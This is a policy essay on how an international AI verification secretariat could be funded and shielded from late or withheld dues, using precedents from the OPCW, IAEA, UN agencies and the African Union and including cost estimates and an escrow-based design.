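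The OPCW sends its inspectors first, then bills the state for costs such as salaries, travel and daily allowances. Inspectors stayed at the large destruction plants around the clock while the plants were operating, so a state's bill depended mainly on how long its plants ran and how many inspectors were there. States without chemical weapons did not have to pay for this work, which probably made the treaty easier for them to accept.

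The OPCW billed states for inspections afterwards, so it had to cover the costs from its other income until they repaid it. It also counted the expected repayments as income, so late repayments could leave a gap in its budget, just as late dues do. The United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stockpiles, were both slow to repay around 2001. This contributed to the shortage that led the OPCW to cut inspections that year.

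Some states are still behind on payments. In the budget decision of November 2025, OPCW members "strongly urge" them to pay immediately. The decision does not list these states or the amounts they owe, and it includes no payment plan for them like the one for members with unpaid dues.

A state under inspection could in principle pressure the OPCW by paying late, but it needed the inspectors to prove that it had destroyed its weapons as required. It had more reason to press for smaller inspection teams, since it would keep the savings. Members that paid only dues had less financial reason to care how many inspectors watched a destruction plant, except when repayments came late.

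This income shrank as the states destroyed their weapons. In the 2000s it came to several million euros a year. Now that Russia and the United States have finished, the OPCW has little left to bill for. It expects to receive €247,835 in 2026 and €187,155 in 2027, or 0.3% and 0.2% of its budgets for those years. The decline does not by itself cause a shortfall, because the work that the states paid for has ended too. But inspectors who once worked at destruction plants at the possessor states' expense now have to be paid from dues when they inspect commercial chemical plants.

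The rule also assumes that the possessor can pay. Syria could not, so the OPCW funded the work there from its regular budget and voluntary contributions. Inspectors may be most needed in a state that is unlikely to repay the cost because it has been through a war or its government has fallen.

The repayment system lasted as long as it was needed because the treaty aimed to eliminate a finite stock of weapons. Verifying limits on an activity with no end date, such as nuclear power or AI development, would produce bills every year, and a government could delay paying them as easily as it delays its dues.

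### A nuclear fuel bank paid for in advance

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit foundation, offered the IAEA $50 million for a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the material used to make fuel for most nuclear power plants. The money came from the investor Warren Buffett. A country whose supply was cut off for political reasons could buy uranium from the reserve, so it would have less reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for weapons. The reserve serves the same aim as safeguards, though it involves no inspections.

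The foundation gave the agency and its members two years to meet two conditions. Governments had to add $100 million in cash or uranium, and the IAEA had to approve the reserve. The United States pledged almost $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan gave $400,000. The foundation extended its deadline, and Kuwait's pledge in March 2009 brought the total to the target.

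Raising the money was the quickest part of setting up the bank. The Board of Governors approved the project in December 2010, by 28 votes to none with six abstentions. Some developing countries worried that the bank would become a reason to deny them enrichment technology. Kazakhstan signed the agreement to host it in August 2015, and the storage building opened two years later. The first uranium arrived in October 2019, thirteen years after the foundation's offer and more than ten years after governments had matched it.

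The roughly $150 million covers setting up the bank, buying about 90 tonnes of uranium and running the bank for an estimated twenty years. The money lasts that long because most of it went on a single purchase and storing the uranium costs little. At the agency's 2024 rate of spending on verification, the same sum would last about eight months.

The donors could have stopped the project by withdrawing before they paid, and the Board could have refused to approve it. Now that the agency has the uranium and the money, no donor can close the bank by refusing to pay. A country that buys uranium pays the market price in advance, and the agency uses the money to replace what it has sold. The buyer must also meet the Board's conditions, including a full safeguards agreement with the agency.

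The bank still depends on other governments, however well funded it is. The uranium is in Kazakhstan, which is landlocked, so the agency had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China. If the estimate of running costs is right, the original money will last until about 2040. The bank will then need new contributions, which no member is obliged to make.

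## What an AI verification secretariat would cost and who would pay

A body that checks limits on AI would probably depend on annual dues, because its work would have no end date and no defeated state would pay for it. So far, governments have set up only a UN discussion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which cannot regulate or enforce. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for guardrails that preserve human oversight and accountability (Guterres 2026).

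### What the proposals say about money

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban the largest training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model) and bring most AI chips into monitored data centres.

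The draft has two short provisions on funding. An Executive Council adopts the budget, and its members pay for it through assessed contributions on a scale they set themselves. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and must make such decisions by consensus. All other countries in the agreement would accept inspections without paying for them or voting on the budget.

Scher and colleagues give no cost figure and include no cash reserve, no penalty for late payment and no rule for a year in which the two governments cannot agree on a budget. A proposal that lacks consensus fails, so either government could block funding without falling into arrears. No single member can do that at the IAEA, where a budget needs a two-thirds majority. One advantage over the older treaties is that two governments that both wanted inspections could settle a budget quickly, without bargaining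 over technical assistance.

Other studies discuss investment more than yearly running costs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, while others would need "major investments". One of its schemes requires special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they can test each other's claims without revealing secrets.

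*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. Much of the technology does not exist yet, and the paper suggests that government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the American military research agency, could fund its development.

Little has been spent on developing AI verification technology. Tom Milton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on it and that about 15 engineers work on it full time. Milton runs a company that builds such technology and wants the British government to fund more of it, but spending would still be small even if his estimates were far off.

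Some proposals take the IAEA as their model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, cites Guterres's support for an AI organization similar to the IAEA. If governments copied the agency's financial rules along with its inspections, members would lose their vote once their arrears reached two years of dues, and the secretariat would have to return unspent money to members.

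### How existing AI bodies are paid

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and reports each year on AI's risks and opportunities. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 but asked the secretary-general to support it "within existing resources". Its secretariat is a team from the UN's digital technology office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, according to the United Nations.

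In February 2026, at the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a reporter asked how a UN system with no money would support the panel. Guterres said he expected to find funding because the panel's purpose was of global interest, and that he expected members to pay their dues. The panel therefore shares the cash problems of its parent organizations. It can probably cope, because it needs only a small staff to summarize existing research and has no power to inspect anyone.

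Guterres also wants a Global Fund on AI to raise $3 billion, several times the IAEA's yearly regular budget. But the money would help countries build their own AI capacity, and a United Nations report proposes voluntary ways to finance it.

The British AI Security Institute is closer to the technical side of a verification body. It says it tests leading AI systems before their release, and it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department plans to give it £66 million in 2025–2026 and then £60 million a year for the next four years, through 2029–2030. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in 2025 that the £240 million for those last four years comes from the department's settlement with the Treasury.

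A four-year plan gives the institute more certainty than any of the three inspectorates has. But £60 million a year is zero nominal growth, and at 2.5% inflation the budget will buy about 7% less in the last year than in the first. One government supplies the whole budget, so the institute does not have to wait for other countries' dues. It mostly tests foreign companies' models and depends on their cooperation. A treaty secretariat would need a right of entry, and many of its payers would be opening their own data centres to it.

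### A rough estimate

The proposals describe the work in enough detail for a rough estimate. The narrow case in the table assumes that the secretariat monitors the 100 largest data centres, mainly with equipment, and employs one travelling inspector for each. The broad case assumes 500 data centres with two resident inspectors each. Scher and colleagues note that the American nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. Both site counts are assumptions.

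The estimate takes most of its unit costs from existing bodies. The OPCW's 2026 budget works out at about €180,000 for each of the 461 posts it had in 2022, including travel and administration, so the estimate uses €200,000 per person. The test-ban organization spends roughly $380,000 (about €350,000) on verification for each certified station, and the estimate uses the same amount for equipment and data analysis at each data centre. The benchmark for test laboratories is the British institute's £60 million (roughly €70 million). The secretariat would have to compete with AI companies for some specialists, so the estimate adds €250,000 a year for each of them, a figure that is a guess.

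| Part of the budget | Narrow case | € million | Broad case | € million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 100 people | 20 | 1,000 people | 200 |
| Monitoring of data centres | 100 sites | 35 | 500 sites | 175 |
| Chip tracking | 50 people | 10 | 250 people | 50 |
| Test laboratories | Half the British institute | 35 | Twice the British institute | 140 |
| Extra pay for specialists | 40 people | 10 | 400 people | 100 |
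| Total | | 110 | | 665 |

The narrow case falls between the OPCW's budget (€82.9 million) and the test-ban organization's (roughly €125 million). The broad case is about one and a half times the IAEA's regular budget and three times what the agency spent on verification in 2024. Both cases cost more than €1 million per site, while the IAEA spends about €300,000 on each of the roughly 700 nuclear facilities it monitors. The difference is plausible because the AI secretariat would also track chips and test models, and in the broad case its inspectors would be on site far more often. But the estimate could also be too high.

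Chip tracking is cheap in both cases because a few companies make almost all advanced AI chips. Under the draft treaty, governments would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The secretariat would check the registers, approve the transfers and watch the factories. Finding hidden chips would fall mainly to national police and intelligence agencies. Their costs would not appear in the secretariat's budget, and neither would any compensation governments paid to owners who moved their chips.

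The largest uncertainty in the cost is how much of the work people must do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Keeping one inspector at a site day and night takes about five people. Doing so at 500 sites would take about 2,500 inspectors and bring the broad budget close to €1 billion.

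Equipment could reduce this cost. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors would not need to monitor every chip. The device is still a schematic design, and it would not find undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that until such tools are ready, states can often make up for them with more physical access. The secretariat would then pay for people first and equipment later. Harack and colleagues expect data centres to need intensive inspection at first and only intermittent inspection later. If one inspector could eventually cover five sites, the broad budget would fall by €180 million.

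Pay is hard to predict too. If each of the 400 specialists in the broad case cost an extra €1 million instead of an extra €250,000, the total would rise by €300 million. But Milton notes that the British institute has attracted staff from American AI companies for a period of public service, so some people will accept less. Higher salaries could not quickly produce 400 specialists in a field that now has about 15 full-time engineers.

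The secretariat would also need money to start. To check what a data centre has declared, it might repeat some of the computations on its own chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000, so 1,000 would cost about $31 million, before the building and electricity. On their figures, 1,000 chips could repeat the largest training run their treaty allows in about 12 days. If an agreement allowed runs a hundred times larger, the secretariat would need a hundred times as many chips to repeat the largest run in the same time, or would have to rely on checking samples.

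### When the largest payers are also the inspected states

Under a UN-type scale of assessments, the United States would pay 22% and China about 20%. Their shares would be about €24 million and €22 million in the narrow case, and €146 million and €133 million in the broad one. If the two split the whole broad budget equally, as the draft treaty would allow, each would owe about €330 million. That is more than the $292.4 million the American administration requested for its dues to all international organizations in 2027.

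These sums are small compared with what the AI industry spends. At the same chip price, the 100,000 H100s in a single large data centre would cost about $3.1 billion, enough to fund the broad budget for more than four years. If the secretariat ran short of money, it would almost certainly be because a government had chosen not to pay or had been slow to pay.

The United States and China mostly pay the IAEA to inspect other countries. Inspections in states with nuclear weapons cost the equivalent of less than 2% of the agency's regular verification budget. An AI secretariat, however, would do most of its work in the United States and China, which Scher and colleagues describe as the centres of most frontier AI development. Each government would pay foreign inspectors to enter its own data centres, some of which hold commercial or military secrets.

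This could make funding more secure, since a government that cut the budget would also weaken the inspection of its rival. But the two might not lose equally, because under the draft treaty each keeps its own intelligence effort and receives everything the secretariat learns. The government with better intelligence could manage with a weaker secretariat, and might prefer one. Other countries would then lose the only inspectors they could rely on.

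The closest precedent is the destruction of chemical weapons, when the United States and Russia were major payers as well as the most heavily inspected states. They sometimes reimbursed the OPCW late, but they needed its inspectors to prove that they had destroyed their weapons. A government that wanted to exceed a limit on AI would have no such need.

### Costs that grow faster than inflation

Nuclear facilities take years to build, so the IAEA has some warning of new work. An AI secretariat might have much less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. At that rate, a secretariat that began by monitoring clusters of 10,000 chips would have to include clusters of about 3,300 after one year and 1,100 after two to offer the same assurance. Smaller clusters are more numerous and harder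 to find.

The draft treaty tries to prevent this by banning research that makes training more efficient. If the ban worked, costs might stabilize. An agreement without the ban would be easier to accept, but the secretariat would need a budget that could grow quickly.

Zero real growth would therefore do damage much sooner than it did at the IAEA. If the number of monitored sites grew by 20% a year, spending per site would fall to 55% of its starting level in a little over three years. At 3% a year, the same decline would take twenty years. Cheaper monitoring equipment could offset some of the decline, but the secretariat would first need money to develop and install it.

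### What a gap of a few months could mean

After an interruption in inspections, the IAEA can remeasure a country's declared uranium to see whether any is missing. An inspector returning to an AI data centre could confirm that all the chips were still there, but could not learn from this what they had computed in the meantime. The operator could also have copied a newly trained model elsewhere.

Even a short interruption in verification could leave enough time to reach the treaty's limit on training. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s would reach it in about 12 days and 100,000 in under three hours. A pause like the one the OPCW ordered for December 2026 would give the smaller cluster time to reach the limit twice. Reaching it would not necessarily be dangerous, because several existing models were trained with more computation than the proposed limit allows. But Scher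 and colleagues also estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up if the United States stopped alone, which is less than the nine months or more that the IAEA routinely waits for the deferred part of its American dues.

Equipment that kept recording during a funding shortage would reduce the damage. Harack and colleagues describe data centres that send out cryptographic commitments, digital fingerprints that let the operator prove later what the chips computed. Inspectors could check the record when the money arrived, as long as nobody had tampered with the equipment. In 2025 they judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort.

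The draft treaty also gives governments another reason to pay, although Scher and colleagues do not present it as a funding rule. If the secretariat cannot be sure enough how chips are being used, the owner must switch them off. Medium-sized training runs also cannot start without written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Read strictly, these rules mean that a government that left the secretariat without inspectors would risk having to shut down its own data centres, a far stronger reason to pay than the loss of a vote. But somebody would still have to confirm that the chips were off, and the United States and China could each veto the secretariat's decisions.

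## Protecting an AI secretariat's budget from its largest payers

An AI verification secretariat with a budget of €200 million a year would fall between the narrow and broad cost estimates. Under a UN-type scale, the United States would owe €44 million and China about €40 million, together 42% of the budget. Most of the inspected data centres would also be in those two countries. All other members together would owe €116 million. If the United States and China stopped paying for two years, the secretariat would be short €168 million, or ten months of spending.

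Late payment alone would leave the secretariat short of cash. If every other member paid in January, their money would last until the end of July. A reserve proportionally as large as the OPCW's would extend that to early September, but most American dues arrive in October at the earliest. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *How to End the United Nations’ Current Financial Crisis* distinguishes this kind of temporary cash shortage from deliberate, political non-payment. A few months of money would cover a delay, but to survive a refusal the secretariat needs enough to last until the government changes its mind or other members agree to pay more.

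### Money set aside in advance

The table compares five ways of holding money in advance. The endowments assume that the secretariat can spend 4% of the fund each year.

| Money held | Total | Paid in by the two largest payers (42%) | How long it could replace their dues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve in proportion to the OPCW's | €21 million | €9 million | 3 months |
| Reserve for a two-year stoppage | €168 million | €71 million | 2 years |
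| Escrow holding two years of every member's dues | €400 million | €168 million | 2 years |
| Endowment replacing the two payers' dues | €2.1 billion | €0.9 billion | Indefinitely |
| Endowment replacing all dues | €5 billion | €2.1 billion | Indefinitely |

A general reserve for a two-year stoppage would require the members that pay reliably to put up €97 million to insure against the two that might not. Governments have resisted a similar arrangement at the United Nations. In 2019 the secretary-general asked members to raise the Working Capital Fund from $150 million to $350 million. *Financing the United Nations Secretariat* (Mir, 2020) reports that the proposal won little support because countries that already paid on time would have had to contribute more. The fund covered more than six months of spending when the United Nations began and about three weeks by 2020.

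Member states may also want to spend a reserve on other things. The General Assembly has twice taken money from another UN reserve, the Special Account, for ordinary spending and building work. A payer could press for this in good years, or wait until the reserve ran out.

Borrowing could replace part of a reserve, but only if all members accept the debt. In December 1961 the General Assembly authorized the secretary-general to issue up to $200 million in bonds at 2% interest to get through a cash shortage. Several members then deducted their share of the repayments from their dues, and Mir says this led to another financial crisis.

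In an escrow arrangement, an independent bank would hold each government's dues and release them to the secretariat on fixed dates. Every member could keep two years' dues on deposit and pay the current year's bill each January. If a government stopped paying, the secretariat would draw on that government's own deposit, so other members would not have to insure it. The United States would deposit €88 million on top of its yearly €44 million, which would add €22 million to each year's bill if spread over four years. The sum is small, but Congress has never approved the one-time cost of ending the deferral of American dues, and escrow would require the same kind of decision.

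A government could defeat escrow by not replenishing its deposit, although this would not affect the secretariat for two years. The government could also pressure the bank. Members would need a bank in a country that would not freeze the money at either large payer's request, and a treaty clause that stopped governments from reclaiming their deposits. The IAEA's fuel bank shows that money paid in advance can outlast its donors' interest, but those donors had to pay only once.

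A full endowment would be the hardest arrangement for a payer to defeat, and also the most expensive. If members built up €5 billion over ten years while paying for the work as usual, their bills would be three and a half times as high during that time. The sum is still modest by the AI industry's standards, at less than twice the price of 100,000 advanced AI chips. But governments could refuse to contribute at any point before the fund was full, and investments can lose value. If markets fell by a quarter, a yearly withdrawal of 4% would drop from €200 million to €150 million. The secretariat would lose more than if the United States stopped paying.

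### What members owe and what happens to late money

Members could also reduce the gap by lowering the ceiling on any one member's share. The United States paid 39.89% of the UN budget under the first scale in 1946 and objected even then to paying more than 25%. *Time for a New Helms–Biden Agreement to Reform the U.N* (Schaefer, 2022) says this was partly out of concern that a member could gain excessive influence through its money. With a ceiling of 10%, the United States and China would owe €20 million each, and if both stopped paying for two years, the secretariat would lose €80 million instead of €168 million.

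The other members' bills would rise by 38%, although they would have few of the data centres. Many would ask why they should pay more so that the two leading AI powers could pay less. Several governments acting together could still cause a budget shortage.

Some evidence suggests that an organization can collect its dues well without its largest payer. The United States left UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, at the end of 1996. UNIDO collected 93.1% of its dues for 2002, its best result since it became a specialized agency (UNIDO, 2003). But it had collected only 84% two years earlier, when the United States had already left, so the departure cannot fully explain the 2002 result.

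A ceiling does not help if members vote for too small a budget. They could reduce this risk by tying the budget to the number of inspected sites. For example, the €200 million might consist of €80 million for fixed costs, such as laboratories, and €800,000 for each of 150 sites. If the number of sites grew by 20%, the budget would rise to €224 million without a new vote. The formula would also have to follow actual rather than forecast inflation, because the IAEA's inflation forecast for 2023 was far too low.

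The formula would commit governments to future bills they could not predict and would give the secretariat a reason to count more sites. A government that wanted a smaller budget could declare several buildings as one data centre, though counting computing capacity instead of buildings would make that harder. A payer could also accept the formula and still not pay.

The secretariat would also need to be able to keep and spend money that arrives late. The United Nations has recently solved only part of this problem, as *How the Revised UN Credit-Return Methodology Works* (Camelli, 2026) explains. The UN now holds credits that result from unpaid dues in a separate account until the dues arrive, and it uses any other credit due to a member in arrears to reduce that member's debt. But late dues still release a credit instead of paying for the cancelled work. Members adopted the rule for four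 years, after the United States had proposed a five-year trial and the G77 and China a three-year one, according to PassBlue.

An AI secretariat could keep late dues for a later year's inspections, up to a ceiling such as half a year's budget, and return anything above that to governments as credits. The main cost would fall on governments that pay on time, which regard credits as their own money and worry that keeping them would make non-payment seem normal. The rule would protect the secretariat against late payment, but not against a government that never pays.

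Finally, other members could promise to cover a gap. Replacing all the missing €84 million a year would raise their dues by 72%. A promise to pay up to a fifth more in an emergency would be easier to obtain and would raise €23 million, enough to cover the two shares for about three months. But a government could then refuse to pay and the work would continue at other countries' expense. Governments that resented this could deduct the extra from their own dues, as some did with the UN bonds.

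### Whether penalties and rewards change when governments pay

Several UN agencies have tried rewarding early payment. The most useful record comes from the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which gives a small discount to members that pay in full by 31 March. Its finance committee set the discount at zero from 2004 to 2008, which allows a rough comparison. According to figures in FAO's *Review of the Incentive Scheme to encourage Prompt Payment of Contributions* (2014), the agency collected an average of 85% of dues in those five years and 89% in the other eight years from 2001 to 2013. The discount seems to have had a small effect, but FAO blames the worst years on delays by major contributors.

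The discount appears to have had no effect on the number of early payers. Twenty members paid early enough to qualify in 2001, when the discount was 1.7%, and 53 did in 2007, when there was none. In a 2005 survey, members said that when they paid depended mainly on their national budget cycles. According to UNIDO, the labour, health, aviation and weather agencies also found no clear benefit from their own rewards for early payment.

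Interest on late dues may work better. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, charges 3% a year from the fourth month and 6% from the seventh. In the early 2000s its members paid 85% to 93% of each year's dues by the end of June. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Assessed and voluntary contributions*, finance officials from across the UN system reviewed the two existing penalty schemes in 1992 and found them "very effective". But ITU members choose their own level of contribution, so they may be more willing to pay. The reviews also did not compare how similar governments paid with and without a penalty.

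Interest on late payments would be trivial for a large payer. On the ITU's terms, the United States would owe about €1 million in interest if it paid its €44 million nine months late. It could also refuse to pay the interest, which would then add to its unpaid debt. In 2015 the ITU's council had to consider writing off 1.86 million Swiss francs of interest and bad debts, according to ITU's *Arrears and special arrears accounts* (2015).

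The threat of losing their vote has pushed some large debtors to pay. Brazil paid the United Nations $106 million at the end of 2019 to keep its vote. It had fallen behind during a recession in which its currency also lost much of its value. The United States narrowly kept its vote in January 1999, according to *United Nations* (1999), a report on American arrears. The threat may have helped bring about the Helms-Biden settlement that November, though Congress won a lower American share of the budget in return.

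The rule does little where a government cannot pay or does not value its vote. ISHR, a human rights organization, reports that Venezuela owed more than sixteen times its yearly UN dues in 2025. The United States owed 1.8 times its yearly dues, just under the limit. Eugene Chen predicted in the casquebleu newsletter that the United States would lose its General Assembly vote in 2027 or 2028, but noted that it would keep its vote and veto in the Security Council.

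A shorter deadline would penalize non-payers sooner. In 2018 the African Union adopted three-stage sanctions that begin after six months of non-payment and become harsher up to two years (African Union 2018). In June 2020 South Sudan's officials were barred from meetings, and the country quickly paid just enough to have the sanctions lifted, according to The Conversation's *How member states and partners impede the African Union’s quest*. By October, though, a third of members were under sanctions, which suggests that quick penalties bring in some money without making prompt payment normal.

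Penalties also fall unevenly. FAO's *The Incentive Scheme and Other Measures to Encourage Prompt Payment of Contributions* (2013) records that members put off interest charges and a one-year rule on voting rights, partly because some warned that these would mainly hurt developing countries in difficulty. In 2026 Russia proposed that the UN hire fewer nationals of countries more than a year behind on their dues and limit new contracts with their companies, which would mainly affect the United States. An AI secretariat could copy these measures, but it should never suspend inspections in a debtor country, because a government trying to avoid inspection would then have a reason to default.

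Research on UN peacekeeping supports keeping the single bill that the inspectorates already send. *The Cost of Peace* (Passmore, Oestman and Shannon, 2025) examines payments to peacekeeping missions from 1990 to 2023. The UN bills most of these missions separately, and payments fell short by an average of 28% a year. Some missions received about 30% of what members owed them and others about 90%. Countries tended to pay more for missions in conflicts that threatened their own security, and a mission's prospects of success mattered less. The results are preliminary, and peacekeeping differs from inspection, but they show how selectively governments pay when the billing allows it.

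Legal rulings have had little effect on governments determined not to pay. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that disputed peacekeeping costs were valid UN expenses. The Soviet bloc still refused to pay its share, and the other members decided not to take away its votes.

### Money from donors, inspected states and companies

To keep donors from steering the secretariat's work, members could limit earmarked gifts to 10% of the budget and accept none from a government behind on its dues. The FAO's members have discussed conditions on gifts from debtors but put off a decision. But a 10% limit would have forced the IAEA to turn down about €114 million of the €156 million in extra gifts it received in 2024. The limit would also have to count loans of staff and equipment, since a donor could offer those instead of money.

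Requiring inspected states to repay the cost of inspections, as states with chemical weapons did, would make the secretariat depend even more on its two largest payers. It would seem fair, since inspections would take place where the data centres are, and it would relieve countries that have none. But if three quarters of the sites were in the United States and China and the secretariat charged site costs to the host countries, the two governments would owe about €124 million, or 62% of the budget instead of 42%. Either could weaken its own inspections by paying late.

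Governments could also cut off a charge on AI companies or computing power, even though it looks more independent. The closest example is the African Union's 0.2% levy on imports from outside the continent, which it introduced in 2017 to pay for its budget. Member states collect the levy and pass on the money, according to the African Union's *FAQs on Financing of the Union*, and by late 2020 only 17 had put it into effect. Even if companies paid the secretariat directly, their governments could outlaw the payments. A charge on chip sales would be especially vulnerable because only a few countries make advanced chips.

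Fees for a service might last longer. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar 2026) lists the ITU and the UN's patent agency as bodies that earn money from services. An AI company might similarly pay for a certificate that let it sell its models abroad, but the certificate would be worth paying for only while governments recognized it.

### One design and three tests

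No single measure protects against both late payment and refusal to pay, so this design combines several. Every member pays one bill a year and keeps two years' dues in escrow, €400 million in total. A €20 million reserve covers mistakes and minor debts. A formula adjusts the budget for inflation and the number of sites. If members cannot agree on a new budget, the old one continues under the formula, so a government cannot cut the secretariat's funding by blocking a decision. The secretariat can spend late dues on postponed work, and it refuses gifts from members that owe dues.

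Members could change the formula only if two thirds of governments agreed and those governments paid at least two thirds of the dues. Neither the United States, which would pay 22%, nor China could block a change alone, but together they could. That would protect them from small states voting for budgets that the two countries would pay much of.

A member that fails to refill its deposit pays interest from the fourth month and loses its vote and its seat on the governing council after six months. After a year, its permission to conduct the largest training runs lapses automatically. Only the lapse is likely to worry a government that can do without the vote, though enforcing it would require the debtor's cooperation.

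If the United States pays its €44 million late, in October, the secretariat takes its monthly share from the American deposit until then, and the October payment refills the account. Inspections continue, and the United States owes about €1 million in interest. A deposit would also help a country like Brazil, whose UN dues more than quadrupled in its own currency between 2010 and 2016. If neither large payer ever paid again, the secretariat would keep its full budget for two years, and then the budget would fall to €116 million.

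**Selective withholding.** In this scenario, the United States objects to the test laboratories, which cost a tenth of the budget, and deducts €4.4 million from its dues. The secretariat takes that sum from the American deposit and keeps the laboratories open. The deposit would last 20 years at that rate, but the United States loses its vote after six months. Losing the vote is a harsh penalty for a shortfall of 2% of the budget, and members might prefer a small allowance for genuine disputes. These rules would not penalize a government that paid in full but obstructed inspectors.

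**Withdrawal.** A government that leaves the treaty forfeits its deposit, so an American departure would leave the secretariat with €88 million. The deposit matters because former members are slow to pay. Six years after leaving UNIDO, the United States still owed it €69.3 million, a debt that had not changed in the previous two years. The American government said that its laws did not allow it to set aside the money and that it could not predict when they would.

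With the American deposit, the secretariat could keep its staff for two years and continue inspecting other countries while governments tried to negotiate an American return. But China would have little reason to accept limits that no longer bound the United States. If China left too, the secretariat would have plenty of money but little to inspect, like the UN inspectors whom Iraq shut out after 1998. The treaty should therefore require members to vote within a year on whether to continue, and to return the remaining money if they vote to stop.

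### The case for letting governments withhold money

Many governments would object to this design in principle. Legislatures control governments partly by refusing them money, and a government that cannot refuse money to an international body loses that control over it. Schaefer argues that the main check on UN spending has historically been the fear that large contributors would refuse to pay. The 129 members with the smallest bills could pass a UN budget by a two-thirds majority, although together they pay less than 1% of the regular and peacekeeping budgets.

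On this view, withholding can improve an organization as well as restrain it. As part of the Helms-Biden settlement, the UN's labour, health and food agencies had to freeze their budgets in cash terms for 2000 and 2001, set up independent oversight offices and adopt codes of conduct. Schaefer adds that agencies funded by voluntary contributions tend to respond best to American concerns because they know their income depends on doing so. By contrast, the Biden administration rejoined the World Health Organization without conditions and, in Schaefer's judgement, gained no influence.

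A secretariat with an insulated budget might also grow beyond its purpose or drift away from it. Passmore and colleagues describe a common theory in political science that governments create international organizations to act for them and keep ways of punishing those that stray, such as refusing them money. The risk is greater for an AI secretariat than for most treaty bodies, since its inspectors would see commercial and military secrets and could hold up valuable training runs. If it leaked those secrets or treated one country unfairly, that country would want to act immediately, but an audit or a two-thirds vote of the members could take years. Assured money could also keep the secretariat going after its work was finished, as happened with the UN's Iraq inspectors.

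Perhaps the most serious objection is that governments would not join. They have rejected much milder rules. In 1988 UN finance officials noted that most governing bodies had not supported proposals to penalize late payment, and the secretary-general's 2019 plan for a larger reserve and a one-year vote rule also failed. Having both the United States and China as members would matter more to the secretariat than having a well-protected budget.

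Supporters of the design can answer that it only stops a single government from cutting the budget on its own. Members acting together could still reduce the budget, dismiss the head of the secretariat and order an outside audit, and the double majority would give the large payers more influence over spending than they have at the United Nations. An inspected state also differs from a legislature overseeing its own government because it has an interest in weaker inspections. When it withholds money, other members cannot tell whether it is objecting to waste or to being inspected.

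Withholding has also been a poor way to hold inspectorates to account. Schaefer concedes that the United States built up about $900 million in peacekeeping arrears after 2017 and gained little from it, and argues that pressure works only when a government ties payment to a specific aim and negotiates for it. The United States attached no known demand to its missing OPCW dues in 2026. Under Helms-Biden, it won reforms by offering to pay old debts in return. An AI treaty could let governments make formal complaints about the secretariat without letting them stop its income.

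The worry about drift is harder to answer. Regular audits and limits on retained money would help, and members could also require a vote every five years to keep the secretariat in existence. But a large payer could then threaten to block renewal, which would restore the leverage the design is meant to remove. If the secretariat instead continues unless members vote to close it, it may outlive its usefulness. For limits on AI, that risk seems smaller, because an unnecessary secretariat would waste €200 million a year, while a short gap in inspections could let a state complete a forbidden training run.

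Each of the two largest payers would have a reason to join, because escrow would stop the other from quietly withholding money for inspections of its own data centres. That will not persuade a government that wants to stay free to leave. Negotiators could start with a trial of a few years, with one year's dues on deposit instead of two. The American deposit would then be €44 million, about the price of 1,500 advanced AI chips. If a government refused even that, the others would have some warning about its intentions before they accepted limits of their own. An American refusal, though, might reflect only the way Congress budgets.
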